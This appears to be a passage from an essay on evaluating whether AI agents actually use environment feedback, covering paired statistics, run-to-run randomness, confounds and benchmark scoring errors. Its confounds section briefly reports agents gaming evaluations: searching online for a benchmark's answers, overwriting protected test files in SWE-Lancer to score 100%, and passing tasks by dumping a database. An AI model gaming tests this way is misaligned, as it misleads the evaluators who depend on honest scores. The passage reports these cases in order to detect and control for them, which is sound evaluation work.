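In the no-feedback run, everything except the observations has to stay the same, including the step limit, as in the search experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A message such as "output unavailable" should replace the observation after every action, whether or not the action worked. If the reply is left empty, an agent may think the action succeeded, because many terminal commands print nothing when they succeed.

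For the changed run, the experimenter should actually fill the disk, not just edit the log. Otherwise an agent that inspects the disk will find evidence against the log, and the test will measure how the agent handles contradictions. Each version also needs a reference solution that passes on that version and fails on the other. If the original repair still passes on the changed version, the changed fact didn't determine which repair was needed.

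| Comparison | Result | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and no feedback | The agent does much better with feedback | Recalled knowledge and luck produce the whole score |
| Normal and changed | The agent solves both versions | The agent repeats one remembered solution |
| Normal and script | The script does badly | That particular routine is enough to pass |

In the first comparison, missing observations may confuse an agent that could otherwise have answered from memory. The changed run avoids this problem because its observations look ordinary. If the script does well, as Patrol does in ALFWorld, a high score can't show that an agent uses much feedback. Chen and Chen recommend publishing a scripted score and a score on an altered interface next to every success rate.

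### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks once with feedback and once without.

| | Solved without feedback | Failed without feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved normally | 104 | 56 | 160 |
| Failed normally | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 112 | 88 | 200 |

The gap is (56 − 8)/200, or 24 percentage points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error for such a paired comparison. Each task counts as +1 if the agent solved it only with feedback, −1 if only without feedback, and 0 otherwise. The variance of these values is 64/200 − 0.24², or about 0.262, and the standard error is √(0.262/200), or 3.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so the gap is probably between 17 and 31 points.

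If the two conditions used different tasks, the interval would be about 9 points either way, and matching the precision of the paired design would take about 310 tasks per condition. Pairing helps because some tasks are easy or hard in both conditions, and comparing results task by task cancels out that shared difficulty.

Pairing also shows how many tasks the agent solves both with and without feedback. Given totals of 160 with feedback and 112 without, that number could be anywhere from 72 to 112. If it is 112, the agent solves every task with feedback that it solves without it. If it is only 72, the agent solves 40 tasks only without feedback, which would suggest that the observations often mislead it.

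McNemar's test uses only the 64 tasks on which the two runs give different results. If feedback made no difference, each difference would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split as uneven as 56 to 8 would occur less than once in a billion tests. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates the test exactly when there are fewer than 25 such tasks and uses an approximation otherwise.

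These calculations assume that the tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks are ten variants of each of 20 templates, the true interval may be much wider. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. Comparing more than two conditions also raises the chance of a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends the paired method to any number of models, and the same approach should work for several conditions.

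The changed run adds information about the 104 tasks that the agent solved both ways. Suppose the agent solves the changed versions of 80 and repeats the original solution on 18. On most of the 80, it evidently read the observation, even though it could have solved the original task without doing so. The 18 are much more worrying because the agent stuck to a solution that no longer worked.

### Why one run can't label a task

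Agents often solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, so the 56 tasks may not all need feedback. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one scaffold, the model Devstral-2 had a 76.2% chance of solving a task in at least one of five runs and a 49.1% chance of solving it in all five. Five runs would therefore give mixed results on about 27% of tasks.

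Suppose that for 32 of the 200 tasks in the example, the agent has a 50% chance of success with or without feedback. On average, 8 of these tasks will fall in each of the four cells of the table. Eight will seem to need feedback and eight will seem to be made harder by it, although feedback makes no difference to any of them. These errors tend to cancel out in the gap, but they leave individual tasks mislabeled.

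Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't reliably remove the randomness from its output. In two such runs on a Django task, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then searched one file in the first run and a whole directory in the second. Only the second run succeeded. A temperature of zero can also change the agent under study. In one scaffold, it lowered the success rate of the model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4%.

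The number of runs needed depends on the question. A few are enough to measure the gap. Miller calculates that if task difficulty is evenly spread, two runs per task reduce the variance of a score by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. Researchers should average each task's runs before further analysis, because four runs of 200 tasks are not 800 independent results. Small differences between agents take more runs to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that a 2-point improvement requires about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent.

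Labeling whether a task needs a tool takes many runs per task and depends on an arbitrary threshold. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, asked each question ten times without tools and counted a tool as unnecessary only if the model was right every time. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, this rule would still label the question as needing a tool about 65% of the time. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) instead treats a question as within a model's ability if at least one of 1,024 attempts is right. The two rules would almost certainly give opposite labels to a question that a model answers correctly half the time.

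Publishing each task's success rates with and without feedback avoids the need for a threshold for labeling the task. Nine successes out of ten with feedback and one out of ten without are good evidence that this agent needs feedback on the task, while six with and four without are not. Any label based on these rates would still apply only to that agent. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) sorts tasks into those that require a tool, those that can be solved from knowledge, and mixtures of both, but Cheng and colleagues found that the same question could require a tool for one model and not for another.

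### Confounds and controls

| Confound | How it can mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prompts | A new instruction changes the score | Keep the prompt fixed, or test each prompt with and without feedback |
| Unfamiliar perturbations | The agent has never seen an empty or altered observation | Train a control agent on perturbed tasks |
| Step budgets | The agent runs out of steps before it recovers | Repeat every condition with a higher limit |
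| Harmless retries | The agent tries everything until something works | Check for unwanted changes and count first attempts separately |
| Leaking side channels | Another input reveals the state or the answer | List every input, then remove or falsify each one |

A prompt for the wrong starting position probably caused much of the apparent effect of hiding the board in XiangqiBench. Even a fixed prompt can affect the conditions differently. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction not to guess lowered some models' accuracy on a web benchmark because they withheld answers they had found. In a no-feedback run, such an instruction could lead an agent to withhold answers it knows, making its recalled knowledge look weaker than it is. Counting unanswered tasks and repeating both conditions with permission to guess would show how much the instruction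 affects the results.

Chen and Chen propose a control agent trained on perturbed games. The test should compare it with an agent given the same amount of extra training on normal games, since any extra practice might help. It should then use a kind of perturbation that neither agent has seen, because an agent can also learn a fixed response to the kinds it practiced on.

Harmless edits are a control that is easier to run. Chen and Chen added an unrelated object to some observations and reordered the objects in others, neither of which should affect the next action. GiGPO-7B's choices changed about as much after these edits (0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1) as when the researchers sampled again from the same input (0.20). This is a useful baseline for their responsiveness score because it suggests that editing the text did not in itself disturb the agent. It doesn't show how the agent would handle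 something as strange as an empty observation.

Step limits matter because recovering from a failed action takes extra steps. If an agent notices the failure but runs out of steps before fixing it, the run is scored the same as if it had noticed nothing. The experimenter should count how many runs hit the limit in each condition. Any increase in the limit has to apply to every condition, because extra steps also help an agent that tries things at random.

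Retries are harder to handle because an agent that reads an error message and corrects its call is doing what the test is meant to detect. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, therefore record success on the first attempt separately from success after a repair. Another group of runs should get the same number of attempts, but with uninformative replies in place of the error messages, to show whether the messages helped. The final check should also reject an agent that submits every possible answer. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a program that outputs the whole database passes 40% of the airline tasks in τ-bench.

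Side channels may be hard to find in advance. Kapoor and colleagues found in their logs that some agents had searched online for a benchmark's answers and that a scaffold contained leaked test data. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the test files were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100%.

Tasks with unguessable answers can reveal whether answers are leaking to the agent. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a benchmark whose hardest knowledge questions are about invented entities. Without feedback, an agent should do no better than chance on such questions, so a higher score means it is getting the answers from another source.

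### Errors in the scoring

Every comparison so far assumes that the benchmark correctly identifies successes. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divides this assumption into two parts. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the check passes if and only if the agent solved the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper assessed with the checklist in 2025, seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

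Two of the reporting gaps are directly relevant to feedback use. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, got credit for publishing the score of a trivial agent, in this case a search engine. Only MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, got credit for reporting statistical significance. Some of these benchmarks may have improved since.

In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues published an audit of four families of tool-calling tests. Experts read the full records of 496 tasks and disagreed with the official result on 92, or 18.5%. The disagreement rate ranged from 9.8% on τ²-Bench Retail, a successor to τ-bench, to 30.5% on LiveMCPBench, which uses a language model as a judge. The audit covered only one agent per benchmark, so the rates may differ for other agents.

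In one wrongly failed task, a user canceled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check looked for "1628", a total that included canceled flights. In one wrongly passed task, a user wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the user to a human without processing the returns. The check counted this as success because the database stayed the same.

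If such errors are equally common with and without feedback, they make the gap look smaller. Let a be the share of real failures that pass and b the share of real successes that fail. Then

measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap

With a = 5% and b = 10%, a measured gap of 24 points corresponds to a true gap of about 28.

Errors that favor one condition can do more damage. An agent without feedback may often give up, and on some tasks, including many of the airline tasks in τ-bench, an agent can pass by doing nothing. A reader could mistake those passes for recalled knowledge. The experimenter should therefore report the score of a do-nothing agent next to the no-feedback score, or remove the tasks that a do-nothing agent passes.

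Experts can also check the scoring by hand. The audit took about 10.8 minutes per task. At that rate, checking both runs of the 64 tasks on which the example's agent had different results would take about 23 hours, compared with 72 hours for all 400 runs. Checking only those 64 tasks would bias the result, because reviewers could find false differences but not missed ones. They should also check a random sample of the other 136 tasks, and they shouldn't know which runs had feedback.

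Using a language model as the judge can add noise. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent on LiveMCPBench 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. That is slightly more than the 4.7 points expected if each of the 95 tasks independently had a 69% chance of success. The agent's behavior varied between runs, but the judge also wrote new grading criteria each time, so fixing the criteria in advance would remove one source of variation.

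Their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, uses code to check facts such as whether a file exists, and uses a language model only to judge qualities such as clear communication. Its results matched the experts' judgments in 401 of 420 cases, and in the other 19 it marked a success as a failure. The audit used different tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but checking facts with code seems sensible wherever possible.

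### Should recall count?

Some researchers regard knowledge as part of an agent's competence. *SMART* (2025) treats unnecessary tool calls as a fault and reports that agents trained to balance tools with their own knowledge made fewer of them and performed better. On this view, an agent that can fix a server from memory should do so, because looking things up takes time and money and exposes the agent to misleading results. Recent experience can be just as useful. In *Experience Rot*, agents that had practiced with the current version of a tool succeeded every time. Even using a side channel may be legitimate. Chen and Chen acknowledge that their tests could lead people to dismiss agents whose use of the action list would be harmless in practice.

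This position is strongest when the agent can tell whether its memory is good enough. The small models that Cheng and colleagues tested often couldn't, or at least didn't act on that judgment. On arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B called a calculator it didn't need in 38.2% of cases, and Llama-3.2-3B failed to call one it needed in 39.0%.

The opposing position is that a score combining recall and feedback use can't be used to predict how an agent will perform after its environment changes. Suppose two agents both solve 80% of tasks with feedback, but without it one solves 75% and the other 30%. If a company moves its logs and renames its tools, the first agent has more remembered solutions that could now be wrong, but the 80% success rate doesn't show this difference.

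The no-feedback score also doesn't predict whether an agent will notice the change, because an agent that could work from memory may still read the log. Only the changed run tests this directly. It penalizes recall only when the recalled knowledge is wrong, so people who think recall should count shouldn't object to it.

Both sides can also agree to exclude instance recall. They disagree about whether to exclude general knowledge, and the right answer depends on what the score is for.

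| Use of the score | Most relevant result |
|---|---|
| Choosing an agent for familiar, stable work | Normal success rate and cost |
| Choosing an agent for unusual or changing systems | Success on changed versions |
| Judging whether training improved feedback use | Gap without feedback, and success on changed versions |
| Judging whether a benchmark requires feedback | Best scripted or no-feedback score |

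Reporting scores with and without feedback would settle some arguments about progress. Suppose the agent in the example replaces an older one that solved 140 of the 200 tasks normally and 80 without feedback, with 72 solved both ways. The normal score has risen by 10 percentage points and the no-feedback score by 16, so the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 24. Most of the rise in the normal score could come from the new agent knowing more.

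The new agent has a smaller gap because it failed fewer tasks without feedback, which left fewer on which feedback could help. It failed 88 tasks without feedback and solved 56 of them with it, or 64%. The older agent failed 120 and solved 68 of them, or 57%. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that the new agent is worse at using feedback. The difference between these rates is too small to be reliable with 200 tasks, and the tasks that the new agent fails without feedback may be harder. The developers could reasonably claim that their agent knows more, but they would need more tasks to claim that it uses feedback better. They would also have to repeat both runs on tasks written after the new model's training to find out whether the extra knowledge is instance recall.
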